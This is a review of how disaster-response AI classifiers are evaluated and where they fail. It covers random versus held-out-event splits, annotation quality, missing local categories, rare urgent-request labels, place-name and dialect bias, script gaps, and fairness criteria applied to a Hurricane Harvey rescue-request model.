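Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, often using 70% for training, 10% for adjusting the model and 20% for the final test. If hundreds of people tweet about the same overflowing reservoir during a flood, a random split puts some of their tweets in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by learning the reservoir's name, which will not help when a different city floods.

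Alam and colleagues created HumAID's standard split by dividing each disaster's tweets separately and then combining the parts. All 19 disasters therefore appear in both training and testing, so the test scores do not show how well a model handles a disaster it has not seen.

A stricter test holds out whole events. The developer trains a model on 18 disasters, tests it on the nineteenth, and repeats this until each disaster has been held out once. This can still be too easy, because holding out Hurricane Dorian, for example, leaves five other Atlantic hurricanes in the training data. Holding out Cyclone Idai would be a better guide to how the model might perform in a part of the world not covered by its training data, but one cyclone isn't enough to judge performance across a continent.

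Several experiments suggest how much familiarity helps:

- **Another dataset.** In the CrisisBench experiments, a neural network trained on CrisisNLP, a collection from 2013–2015, reached an F1 of 0.832 on that dataset. One trained on CrisisLex reached only 0.689. The datasets differ in their annotators and original labels as well as their disasters, so new disasters explain only part of the gap.
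- **Other types of disaster.** Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeCrisisMB*, used HumAID's labels throughout, which avoids that problem. With 20 labeled examples per category, a model trained on hurricane tweets scored 74.1 out of 100 on other hurricane tweets. One trained on floods, wildfires and earthquakes scored 70.0.
- **Later in the same disaster.** Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, trained models on the first half of each disaster's time span and tested them on the second. F1 was 4.1 points lower on HumAID, and 6.5 points lower on a Hurricane Sandy dataset, than when the same amount of training data came from both halves.

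The last of these experiments shows that a random split can overstate a model's performance even within a single disaster, because what people write about changes within days. None of the experiments measures transfer to a new country or language.

### Who labels the posts

Paid online workers labeled both CrisisMMD and HumAID. For CrisisMMD, they had to know English and pass test questions. For HumAID, workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk had to label at least six of ten trial tweets correctly. Each later batch of 30 tweets contained ten that experts had already labeled, and workers had to get at least seven of those right.

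These checks test whether workers understand the categories, but not whether they know the affected place. For example, a Houston resident would recognize that the invented post "Brays is over the bridge by the church" describes a flooded bayou, but a worker elsewhere might choose "not humanitarian" or "can't judge".

HumAID includes a tweet only if at least two of three workers agreed on its label, which reduced 109,612 sampled tweets to 77,196. The rule kept 74% of the tweets from disasters outside the US and the Atlantic hurricane zone, compared with 68% of those from the US mainland, so workers don't seem to have disagreed more about tweets from unfamiliar countries. But all of these tweets were in English, and workers who don't know a place can agree on the wrong label.

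### Categories that miss local needs

A dataset's categories limit what a model trained on it can identify. CrisisMMD has no category for requests, so a tweet asking for water must be labelled something like "affected individuals" or "other relevant information". HumAID has a category for "requests or urgent needs", but its definition mentions supplies, money and blood, not rescue. Workers could also give each tweet only one label, so the label for a post reporting a death and asking for insulin would leave out either the death or the request.

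Carvalho, Akhtar and colleagues asked people in Ghana and Mauritius which types of information would help disaster responders. Their study, *A collaborative taxonomy of social media indicators for localised disaster response*, appeared in the disaster studies journal *Jàmbá* in October 2025. They took 113 types of information from humanitarian reports and earlier research, reduced them to 39, and surveyed 104 people, mostly from government and universities. They analyzed 100 complete responses, in which people rated each type from 1 (extremely unlikely to help) to 5 (extremely likely to help). The table shows some of the average ratings.

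| Type of information | Ghana | Mauritius |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to crops and livestock | 4.26 | 4.15 |
| Damage to buildings, roads and bridges | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Injured, missing or trapped people | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Items for people with disabilities | 4.00 | 3.32 |
| Weather information | 3.63 | 4.20 |
| Children affected or missing | 4.58 | 1.55 |

Damage to crops and livestock was the highest-rated kind of damage in Ghana and the second-highest in Mauritius. HumAID has no category for it, so a tweet about drowned cattle would probably count as "other relevant information". CrisisBench excludes tweets labeled "animal management" as not relevant to humanitarian aid, although that label could be one of the most important for a family that lives off its herd.

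Carvalho and colleagues emphasize the contrast over children, giving the Mauritian rating as 1.85 in their introduction and 1.55 in their results. The contrast may come from an error rather than a real difference in priorities. Mauritian respondents rated all 11 vulnerable groups between 1.44 and 1.85, but everything else between 3.32 and 4.20. If the scale for the vulnerable groups was accidentally reversed, the corrected ratings would be 4.15 to 4.56, similar to those in Ghana. Indigenous people would also move from the highest-rated group to the lowest, which would make more sense for an island that had no permanent inhabitants before European settlement.

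Some smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, food and water scored 4.00 in Ghana and 3.69 in Mauritius, but only about 30 people in each country rated them. The survey was mainly in English, and the team recruited largely through professional networks, so it probably missed many rural residents and speakers of Twi, Ewe or Mauritian Creole.

The team did not test its categories on real posts. It proposes the following process for doing so:

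1. Collect posts from the platforms that people in the country use.
2. Have the model select the posts it is least certain about, so that annotators spend their time where it helps most.
3. Have several people label each post, under fair working conditions.
4. Use these labels to adapt a model already trained on humanitarian data.
5. Test the model on new posts, and repeat until it is accurate enough to use.

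Carvalho and colleagues also recommend ongoing feedback from local experts, accuracy measures that reflect local priorities, and controlled comparisons with models that use universal categories. These comparisons are essential because posts may rarely mention the categories that officials value and may describe needs that officials did not list.

### Why urgent requests are hard to learn

Only 2,619 tweets in HumAID, or 3.4%, are labelled as requests or urgent needs. Half of them come from Hurricane Maria and the 2018 floods in Kerala, India. The 2019 Pakistan earthquake has 13 such tweets in the training set and four in the test set, so a single test tweet changes the measured recall by 25 percentage points.

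A model trained to minimize its average error gains little from learning a rare category. If it never predicts "request", it gets only 3.4% of tweets wrong as a result. The weighted F1 in HumAID's published results can hide this failure, as overall accuracy can, because it weights each category by its size. If a model's F1 on requests fell from 0.7 to zero, the weighted score would drop by only about 0.02.

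Requests appear much easier to classify in CrisisBench, where BERT reached an F1 of 0.905 on them. But 6,532 of the 7,004 requests come from one source dataset, which covers disasters including the 2010 earthquakes in Haiti and Chile. A model could therefore do well partly by recognizing that dataset's style. This may help explain why CrisisSense-LLM, which was also trained on CrisisBench, identified requests much more reliably than infrastructure damage.

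DeCrisisMB addressed a related problem that arises when a new disaster leaves little time for labeling. In a common method called pseudo-labeling, a model learns from a few labeled tweets, labels others, adds those it labeled most confidently to its training data, and repeats the process. If it recognizes prayers more easily than requests, it adds more prayers, becomes better at recognizing them, and increasingly misses requests.

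Zou and colleagues observed this even though they had selected equal numbers of tweets from eight HumAID categories. The imbalance came from the model's own labels, not from the rarity of requests. To correct it, they stored the confident labels in a separate queue for each category and drew equally from every queue in each round of training. The table shows macro-F1, which counts each category equally, for hurricane tweets.

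| Human-labeled tweets per category | Pseudo-labeling | Best other method tested | DeCrisisMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.7 | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| 50 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

The method helped most when there were very few labels, and its advantage disappeared by 50 labels per category. A team that could spend a few more hours on annotation might not need it. The test also contained as many requests as prayers, unlike the tweets from a real disaster. Suppose a model finds 80% of requests and wrongly flags 5% of other tweets. About 70% of the tweets it flags are real requests if requests make up one-eighth of all tweets, as in this test, but only 36% are if requests make up 3.4%, as in HumAID.

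DeCrisisMB used BERT and predates today's large language models. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) continues this line of work with newer models, but again uses HumAID, drawing on ten of its disasters. Sampling equally from each category does not balance the places the tweets come from. If half of the requests come from Maria and Kerala, about half of any extra requests a model is trained on will also come from those two disasters.

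### New data since Twitter became X

X ended free access to its API, the interface software uses to collect posts, in 2023, according to *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*. Researchers can still use the official API, but its cost gives them a reason to keep using older collections. CrisisNLP's *HumAID* page offers 47,868 of the dataset's labeled tweets for direct download and the other 29,328 on request.

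Much of the research from 2026 still depends on these archives. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) adds new labels to HumAID tweets and calls HumAID the most comprehensive English-language disaster tweet resource. Jiang and Radenkovic trained their classifier on CrisisBench. Models in these studies therefore learn about disasters from posts written between 2010 and 2019, before many of today's place names, hashtags and platform habits came into use. Other studies generate artificial posts, as in *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026).

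*OPOR-Bench* (2025) shows that researchers can still collect new data. It used the official X API to gather posts about disasters and other crises, from a week before each event to a month after. It also used Wikipedia and EM-DAT, an international disaster database, to identify 368 events that were not in earlier datasets, and added news articles cited on each event's Wikipedia page. The new events greatly widen the range covered, but a local flood without a Wikipedia page would have no articles to add. News reports can describe the damage to a town, but they rarely include residents' requests for help.

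Posts from other platforms could fill more of the gap. Facebook was the main platform among respondents in Ghana and Mauritius, but Carvalho and colleagues note that it has restricted outside access to personal posts, comments and some group discussions. They suggest that countries negotiate emergency access with platforms before a disaster, set up channels where residents can choose to report their needs, and organize local volunteers to reach people whose posts remain unavailable.

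## How models treat place names, regions and dialects

Before a crisis-response model is trained on labeled disaster posts, its underlying language model has already learned from books, encyclopedias and web pages, which mention some places and use some dialects far more than others. The model may therefore give different results for two posts about the same kind of emergency because they name different towns or use different words.

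### The name-swap test

One way to look for geographic bias is to change only the place name in a post and check whether the model's output changes. For example, the test would replace only "Harris County" in "People in Harris County need help". Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Social Biases Behind Location Names in Contextual Word Embedding Models*, applied this test to a classifier of tweets about Hurricane Harvey.

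They define fairness with this condition:

P(Ŷ(A ← a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here x is the name of a place, A is a social attribute such as income, a is the place's actual level (for example, low) and a′ is the opposite level. U is the text the model learned from, Ŷ is its prediction and y is a possible result. The arrow marks an imagined change. This means the model should be just as likely to make a given prediction about a poor county as if that county were rich.

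Researchers can test for income bias by replacing a county's name in a tweet with the name of a richer county. This is a practical substitute because they can't change a county's wealth and regenerate everything written about it. However, the swap changes more than income. A tweet about Hurricane Harvey makes less sense if it names a county in Montana, so a less confident prediction could reflect geographic patterns the model has learned instead of a social bias.

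### County names in pretraining text

Wu and colleagues first looked for a source of bias in the training text of BERT and the older ELMo, two models that represent each word according to its context. They ranked all 3,142 US counties on eight SVI measures, such as income, poverty and limited English. For each measure, they counted how often the names of the top 5% and bottom 5% of counties, about 157 each, appeared in the text as phrases such as "harris county". For most measures, one group's names appeared more than four times as often as the other's.

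The counts are rough. For BERT, they cover 800 million words of books but leave out Wikipedia, which supplied another 2.5 billion words of training text. About 30 states have a Washington County, and the name alone doesn't show which one a writer means. Counties with many apartment buildings also tend to have large populations, which gives writers more reason to mention them.

The team next tested whether the models associated the names with good or bad circumstances. They compared the vectors for sentences such as "People are in Harris County" with those for "People are delighted" and "People are desperate". In BERT, the associations differed significantly between the high and low groups for income, poverty, mobile homes and multi-unit housing. In ELMo, they differed for income, limited English and multi-unit housing. For these measures, the group whose names appeared more often had the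 more positive associations. Some of the differences were small, with the smallest in BERT at about 0.2 standard deviations.

### Removing the influence of a name

The debiasing method of Wu and colleagues relies on the fact that a place name changes how BERT represents the words around it. The software runs the phrase "People in … need help" through the model twice, with and without the name. For each position in the vectors, it divides the value with the name by the value without it, and averages this ratio over the surrounding words. The result, b, estimates how strongly the name affects that position. The software then adjusts the corresponding value v in the name's own vector:

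d = v / (α + log b)

The new value is d. Wu and colleagues set α to 5 and β, which appears to be the base of the logarithm, to 1,000. If the name doubles the surrounding values, b is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.1, so the software divides v by 5.1. It divides v by 4.9 if the name halves the surrounding values, and by 5 if the name doesn't change them.

For ratios like these, the formula mainly shrinks the whole name vector to about a fifth of its size. A classifier might then give more even predictions simply because every place name has less influence. The formula also doesn't cover negative ratios, which have no logarithm but can occur because the values in these vectors can be positive or negative.

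The method reduced the measured associations. On the four measures where BERT had shown significant differences between groups, those differences fell by more than half and were no longer significant. An older method, which the team had set up to remove associations with wealth, did fairly well on income but less well on the other seven measures. The corrected vectors were about as good as the originals for grouping ordinary words by meaning.

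### The result on Harvey tweets

For the name-swap test, the team used a BERT classifier from an earlier disaster-mapping system. They took Harvey tweets from CrisisMMD that named a county and that annotators had labeled "affected individuals", then replaced the county's name with the names of other counties. They ranked the counties by the probability the classifier assigned to that label, and compared this ranking with the counties' ranking on each of 34 SVI attributes.

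Among the counties in the top and bottom 1% of predictions, the median correlation was 0.442 before debiasing and 0.137 afterward. But selecting these counties, about 62 in all, by the classifier's own ranking inflates the correlation, because it leaves out all the counties in the middle that the classifier barely distinguished.

For all US counties, the median p-value rose from 0.021 to 0.289. With 3,142 counties, a p-value of 0.021 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04. If the relationship were linear, keeping only the 2% of counties with the most extreme predictions would raise that correlation to roughly 0.11. The reported correlation was much higher, at 0.442, so there may have been a real association among those counties, but there was almost none for a typical county.

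A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the predictions changed. If the probability were 75.1% for every rich county and 75.0% for every poor one, the ranking would separate them perfectly, yet no tweet would get a different label. After debiasing, the classifier gave the correct label an average probability of 74.95%, but Wu and colleagues don't report the figure from before, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. BERT and ELMo also date from 2018. The study is good evidence that place names can affect a crisis classifier, but only weak evidence of the size of that effect today.

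### Training on swapped names

Another remedy is to put the swapped names into the training data. Tamagnone, Fekih and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Inclusive and Bias-aware Humanitarian Response Entry Classification*, tried this with excerpts from aid agency documents and news reports. They swapped Syria, Venezuela and Canada, and measured the change in the probability of each label:

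shift = (probability with the new name − probability with the old name) × 100

In one model, replacing "Venezuela" with "Canada" lowered the probability of the COVID-19 label by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The researchers then added copies of the training excerpts with the country names swapped and the labels unchanged, to train models not to rely on the country when predicting a label. Their overall measure of country bias, the sum of the shifts across labels, fell from between 3.7 and 9.8 in the original models to less than 0.2, with no drop in F1.

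The method is simple and worked very well on this test. But the test used the same three countries as the extra training data, so it doesn't show whether the models would treat other countries, such as Yemen or Haiti, more evenly. Only 13 of the 200 original test excerpts about countries were about Venezuela, and none of the text came from social media.

### Place names and newer models

Place names also affect the latest models, at least when they assess images. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that accept both images and text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They showed the models satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. They varied only a sentence naming the place, which never mentioned a disaster.

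| Place named in the request | Damage reported when buildings were intact | Damage reported when buildings were damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| The place shown, which had a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |

Naming the correct place made the models more likely to report damage whether or not a building was damaged, so it did not help them tell damaged buildings from intact ones. Naming a place with no well-known disaster made them miss more damage, which could harm a little-known town hit by its first disaster.

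The researchers also asked the models to send one rescue team to either a damaged site or an undamaged one. The models chose the undamaged site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the name linked to a disaster than when the damaged site had it.

The effect seems to come from what models have learned about past disasters. It was larger for disasters the models had more information about, with a correlation of 0.55. In models with public weights, naming the place and date of a recent disaster they did not recognize did not increase false alarms. Prompting the models to rely only on the image reduced the effect of the place and date from 14.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but it also reduced their detection of real damage by 21.3 points.

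This experiment used images of buildings. Unlike an image, a post can state the emergency outright, but a vaguer post, such as "water in our street, some people stuck", leaves more room for a place's reputation to affect the result. A text version of the experiment could use two copies of the same post, one naming a famous disaster site and the other an obscure village.

Some models favor certain regions even on everyday questions. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on 100 neutral prompts that forced a choice. GPT-3.5 showed the strongest regional preferences, with a score of 9.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the weakest, with 2.5. Some models named a specific region even when the prompt described the options as equivalent.

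### Large language models on posts from 19 disasters

Name swaps test one word at a time, while *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* compares how well models handle whole tweets from different disasters. The 2024 study ran three OpenAI models and three open models on the 15,160 test tweets in HumAID, leaving out the "other relevant information" category. GPT-4o did best overall, with an F1 of 0.762 when given no examples, but a smaller model fine-tuned on HumAID had reached 0.78.

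The OpenAI models did best on earthquakes, where GPT-4 reached 0.76 with ten examples per category, and worst on floods, where scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Scores differed more between individual events than between disaster types. In some tests, the Llama models scored 0.27 on the Sri Lanka floods and 0.33 on Cyclone Idai.

All six models reportedly did better on disasters in English-speaking countries. For GPT-4o the gap was probably small, because it scored 0.76 on the other countries, almost the same as its overall result. Mistral's scores are hard to reconcile with the claim, because with five examples per category it scored 0.62 on countries where English is not the main language but only 0.516 overall.

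"English-speaking" describes the country, not the tweet's author. Every tweet in HumAID is in English, so the comparison doesn't cover posts in Spanish or Sinhala. The English-speaking group also appears to include Hurricane Maria, although most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. The team chose not to infer users' demographics, so the results can't show whether a model works worse for poorer people, a particular ethnic group or non-native speakers of English.

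The results by category are also uncertain. In the paper's introduction, all the OpenAI models have an F1 below 0.60 on requests and urgent needs. In its appendix, they score 0.68 to 0.71 without examples, and GPT-4o scores 0.85 with ten. GPT-4o's appendix scores average 0.86 across the nine categories, but that average should equal its overall F1 of 0.762. The evidence that GPT-4o confuses categories is clearer. It labeled 24% of requests as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts, so a responder who looked only at posts labeled as requests would have missed them.

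The team also used a regression to test how writing style related to whether a model labeled a tweet correctly. Each typo was associated with about 6% lower odds of a correct label from GPT-4o and 4% lower odds from Mistral. Neither result was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes typos as a vulnerability. Length had a clearer association, with an extra 100 characters linked to about 16% lower odds for GPT-4o and 31% for Mistral. Hashtags in the middle of a tweet often led to more errors, perhaps because they interrupted the sentence.

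None of these features measures dialect. A spelling checker might count "fixin" as a typo, but it would not detect the dialect grammar in "creek done come up in the house".

### Demographic cues in emergency calls

Researchers can test the effect of demographic cues more directly with emergency calls. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts, in English and Mandarin Chinese. In ten pairs, one version mentioned a person's Islamic dress, Muslim name or race and the other did not. The other five pairs compared a woman with a man. The team asked 11 models to choose one of five priority levels, from no police response to the most urgent. They repeated each call 30 times with slightly different opening and closing phrases, which produced 19,800 outputs.

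The team calculated the difference in average priority between the two versions, then averaged these shifts regardless of direction. In six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, the average shift was 0.015 levels. In the nine more ambiguous scenarios, such as someone loitering near a monument, it was 0.207 levels, equivalent to moving about one call in five by one level. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous scenarios. Guey and colleagues seem to have divided the scenarios after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new scenarios.

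The language also mattered, as the average shifts show.

| Cue | English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The direction of the shift depended on the situation. When a man left a bag in a subway station, describing him as visibly Muslim raised the average priority, but the same kind of cue lowered it for a man loitering near a monument. When a caller reported being followed home at night, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the average priority in English by 0.22 levels. A test that averaged shifts in both directions could therefore miss much of the bias.

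Guey and colleagues used constructed police calls, not disaster posts, and did not judge which priority was correct. Their finding about ambiguity could still matter for disasters, because many posts give little detail. A model might rely more on a name or a way of speaking when judging the urgency of "Anyone got a kayak?" than when judging "Four people on the roof, water rising."

### African American English

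Much of the research on dialect bias concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) notes that not all African Americans speak it and that some of its speakers are not African American. The study inferred dialect by combining tweets' locations with census data on race, and released 830,000 tweets associated with African American demographics.

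Researchers have found problems in several general language tools:

- **Toxicity detectors.** *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes systems that associate features of the dialect with toxic language.
- **Text generation.** Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, found that six language models performed worse on the dialect than on mainstream English. They asked the models to convert text between the two and to fill in hidden phrases.
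- **Reward models.** Developers use these models to score answers when training a chatbot. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that their agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English.
- **Newer open models.** *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they preferred to continue text in standard English even when the preceding text was in the dialect. Grammar such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran reduced the preference more than changing the prompt or fine-tuning did.

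None of these tests measures how many calls for help a crisis classifier would miss. A model can continue a dialect sentence in standard English and still recognize that its author is trapped. The toxicity results suggest a more direct risk. If a team removes offensive posts before looking for requests, a biased detector could discard a call for help before the crisis classifier receives it.

The closest evidence comes from public health. *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022) cites an earlier finding by Lwowski and Rios that software for detecting posts about influenza was biased against African American English. Finding reports of illness is similar to finding reports of flood damage, but researchers do not appear to have published an equivalent comparison for disaster posts.

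A city's racial makeup is a poor substitute for testing a model on dialect directly. Lwowski and colleagues labeled more than 14,000 tweets from 15 US cities and found that the performance of offensive-language detectors varied by city. The detectors wrongly flagged African American English as offensive, but their performance did not correlate with the cities' minority populations. The dialect varies by region, and people in different cities discuss different subjects. To test a flood classifier, researchers would need speakers of the dialect to write or check pairs of posts that report the same emergency in African American English and mainstream American English, then compare the model's recall on the two sets.

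### Urgency in different languages

Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran this kind of paired test across languages in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*. They used a chatbot to write 100 short disaster scenarios in English and machine-translated them into 29 other languages. They then used Llama 3.2, a family of small open models from Meta, to rate the urgency of each version.

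Llama 3.2's ratings varied widely by language. It rated a major gas leak "critical" in English and Indonesian, "high" in Spanish, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. It gave a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages. The model officially supports just eight languages, so these results are a reason to avoid using it in others, but they don't measure what the best current models can do.

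Some of the differences may come from the translations. Llama 3.2 rated the gas leak "medium" in Chinese, but the Chinese text reads more like "atmosphere leak". Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that people's ratings were much more consistent across languages. However, they recruited only two people for each of four languages, and their published figures on how ratings changed don't clearly support the claim.

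### Messages typed in another script

Many people also type their language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn care in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. About four in five Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Eight models sorted the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and those with too little information.

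Every model had a lower overall F1 on the messages in Latin letters. The gaps were usually largest in Nepali, where they reached 24 percentage points. The table shows the average results for four of the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Correct label | Model's label | Usual script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Too little information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
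| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |

These models recognized nearly as many emergencies in Latin letters as in the usual script. Most of the loss in performance came from non-emergencies, which the models more often labeled as emergencies or as having too little information. In a disaster, these errors could still delay help by filling the queue with messages that someone has to check.

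Khullar and colleagues confirmed that the script itself affects scores by translating 453 other health messages into both the usual script and Latin letters. Scores were 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters, although the content was the same. A fairly simple remedy was to have GPT-4o convert the real messages back to their usual script before sorting. This raised GPT-4o's F1 from 75.9% to 80.1% and that of Qwen3, an open model, from 70.5% to 78.0%. Both were then close to their results on messages that people had originally typed in the usual script.

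Another approach limits the model's role in triage. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only extracts symptoms from a message, and rules that clinicians can edit determine whether those symptoms indicate an emergency. A disaster version could extract the number of people, the water level and any medical needs, then apply one set of rules to posts from every town. The model would still have to interpret the Haitian Creole "dlo a ap monte nan kay la" well enough to record that water is rising inside a house.

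## How fairness is audited, and what the audits can miss

An auditor of a crisis-response model first has to decide which results should be equal across groups. The model could flag the same share of posts from each group, find the same share of each group's requests for help, or be right equally often when it flags a post. The model usually can't do all three if requests for help make up a larger share of one group's posts than another's.

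### Three fairness criteria

Suppose a classifier flags posts that ask for rescue. Let Ŷ be its output (1 if it flags the post, 0 if not), Y the correct label, and A the group the post comes from (a or b).

Independence means that the model flags the same share of posts from both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Separation means that the model makes errors at the same rate in both groups. Its recall must be equal, and so must its false alarm rate, the share of other posts that it wrongly flags:

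P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

Sufficiency means that the output is equally trustworthy for both groups. A flagged post must be as likely to be a real request in one group as in the other, which is equal precision, and the same must hold for posts the model did not flag:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b), for ŷ = 1 and ŷ = 0

In a hypothetical flood that hits the east of a city harder than the west, 1,000 posts come from each side. Of these, 300 from the east and 100 from the west are real requests for help. The model has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% on both sides, so it satisfies separation.

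| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 300 | 100 |
| Real requests flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Other posts flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 31% | 17% |
| Precision | 77% | 47% |

The model fails the other two criteria. It flags nearly twice as many posts from the east as from the west, and more than half of the flagged posts from the west are false alarms. A crew that keeps finding nobody in the west may start to ignore alerts from there.

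The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If p is the share of posts that are real requests, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If a model finds the same share of requests and has the same false alarm rate in both regions, but requests make up a different share of posts in each, its precision must also differ, unless it finds no requests or raises no false alarms. To match its precision in the east while still finding 80 requests in the west, the model could wrongly flag only about 23 western posts. Its false alarm rate in the west would then be 2.6% instead of 10%, which breaks separation, the requirement that the model find the same share of requests and have the same false alarm rate in both regions.

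Enforcing independence would do more harm here. If the model had to flag 200 posts from each side, it would miss at least 100 real requests in the east and flag at least 100 irrelevant posts in the west. Equal recall is the most useful of these goals for rescue, because people can die when a request is missed, whereas a false alarm wastes a crew's time. But crews are scarce in a disaster, so false alarms can also lead to deaths.

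### Testing a model that predicts a rate

Some disaster models predict a number for each area, such as requests per 1,000 households, instead of labeling posts. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, adapted the three criteria to such models. With S as the predicted rate, Y as the actual rate, and 1 and 0 as the two groups, the criteria become ratios:

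- Independence: P(S | A = 1) / P(S | A = 0)
- Separation: P(S | A = 1, Y) / P(S | A = 0, Y)
- Sufficiency: P(Y | A = 1, S) / P(Y | A = 0, S)

A model that satisfies a criterion has a ratio of 1 throughout. The probabilities in the ratio are hard to calculate directly because a rate can take any value, so Steinberg and colleagues train a second model to classify areas by group. If it can do this from the predicted rate alone, the predictions differ between groups and violate independence. For separation, they check whether a classifier given the actual rate becomes more accurate when it is also given the predicted rate. For sufficiency, they check whether a classifier given the predicted rate becomes more accurate when it is also given the actual rate.

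The estimate for independence is

(n₀ / n₁) × the average of ρ / (1 − ρ)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of areas in each group and ρ is the second model's probability that an area belongs to group 1.

In one simulation, the actual values differed between two groups but the predictions did not. The independence ratio was 1.007, close to the ideal of 1, while the separation and sufficiency ratios were 6.4 and 10.0. The equivalent in a disaster would be a model that predicts equal need in two districts when one needs far more help.

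Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make an unfair predictor look fair if the second model is poor. Suppose 25 of 100 areas are in group 1 and the second model learns nothing, so it gives every area a probability of 0.25. The estimate is then 3 × (0.25 / 0.75), or 1, which indicates fairness.

### An audit of rescue requests after Harvey

Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, used this method to test a model of rescue requests in the Houston metropolitan area during Hurricane Harvey. A random forest combines many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.

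The team bought about 45 million tweets that matched a list of keywords. They selected those that were posted between 27 and 31 August 2017 and contained a Houston-area ZIP code, then read them to find rescue requests, which gave 962 unique addresses. They added 1,229 addresses that volunteers had gathered from social media and online forms. The two lists shared 383 addresses, so the total was 1,808, of which the team could use 1,807.

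The team then calculated the number of requests per 1,000 households in each census block group. Only 534 of the area's 3,017 block groups had any requests, and the team used only these to build the model. The other 82% included places that stayed dry, but also any flooded places where nobody sent a request that the team could find.

The team kept the seven of 25 social and environmental characteristics that best predicted the request rate. Five described the land, including elevation and the share of roads in a flood zone. The other two were the share of homes occupied by renters and the share of households with no computer or similar device. The model explained 19% of the variation in request rates when tested on block groups that the individual trees had not used. Its typical error was about 8 requests per 1,000 households, more than the average rate of 5 to 6.

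The fairness test covered nine sensitive attributes: the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), its four parts and four measures of digital access. For each attribute, it compared the most advantaged quarter of block groups with the rest.

| Sensitive attribute | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVI | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.002 |
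| Household composition and disability | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.021 |
| Minority status and language | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Housing and transportation | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.116 |
| No computer or device | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| No internet | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Cellular data plan | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| Smartphone | 1.006 | 1.005 | 1.001 |

The only notable deviation was in sufficiency for housing and transportation, a category that covers apartment buildings, mobile homes, crowding, institutional housing and households without a vehicle. In this category, the same predicted rate corresponded to slightly different actual rates in the two groups. The ratio was 1.116, below the 1.25 threshold Mihunov and colleagues used for unfairness, and they concluded that the model was fair.

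The low accuracy makes this conclusion less reassuring, because a model that predicted the same rate for every block group would satisfy independence and separation perfectly but be useless to a responder. The team ran the same test on a model of Boston house prices that explained 88% of the variation, and that model failed badly, with an independence ratio of 11.45 for a variable based on the share of Black residents. So the test can detect a large disparity when a model's predictions are accurate enough to contain one.

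The grouping may also have hidden differences, because the less advantaged group contained three-quarters of the block groups and so combined the poorest places with fairly average ones.

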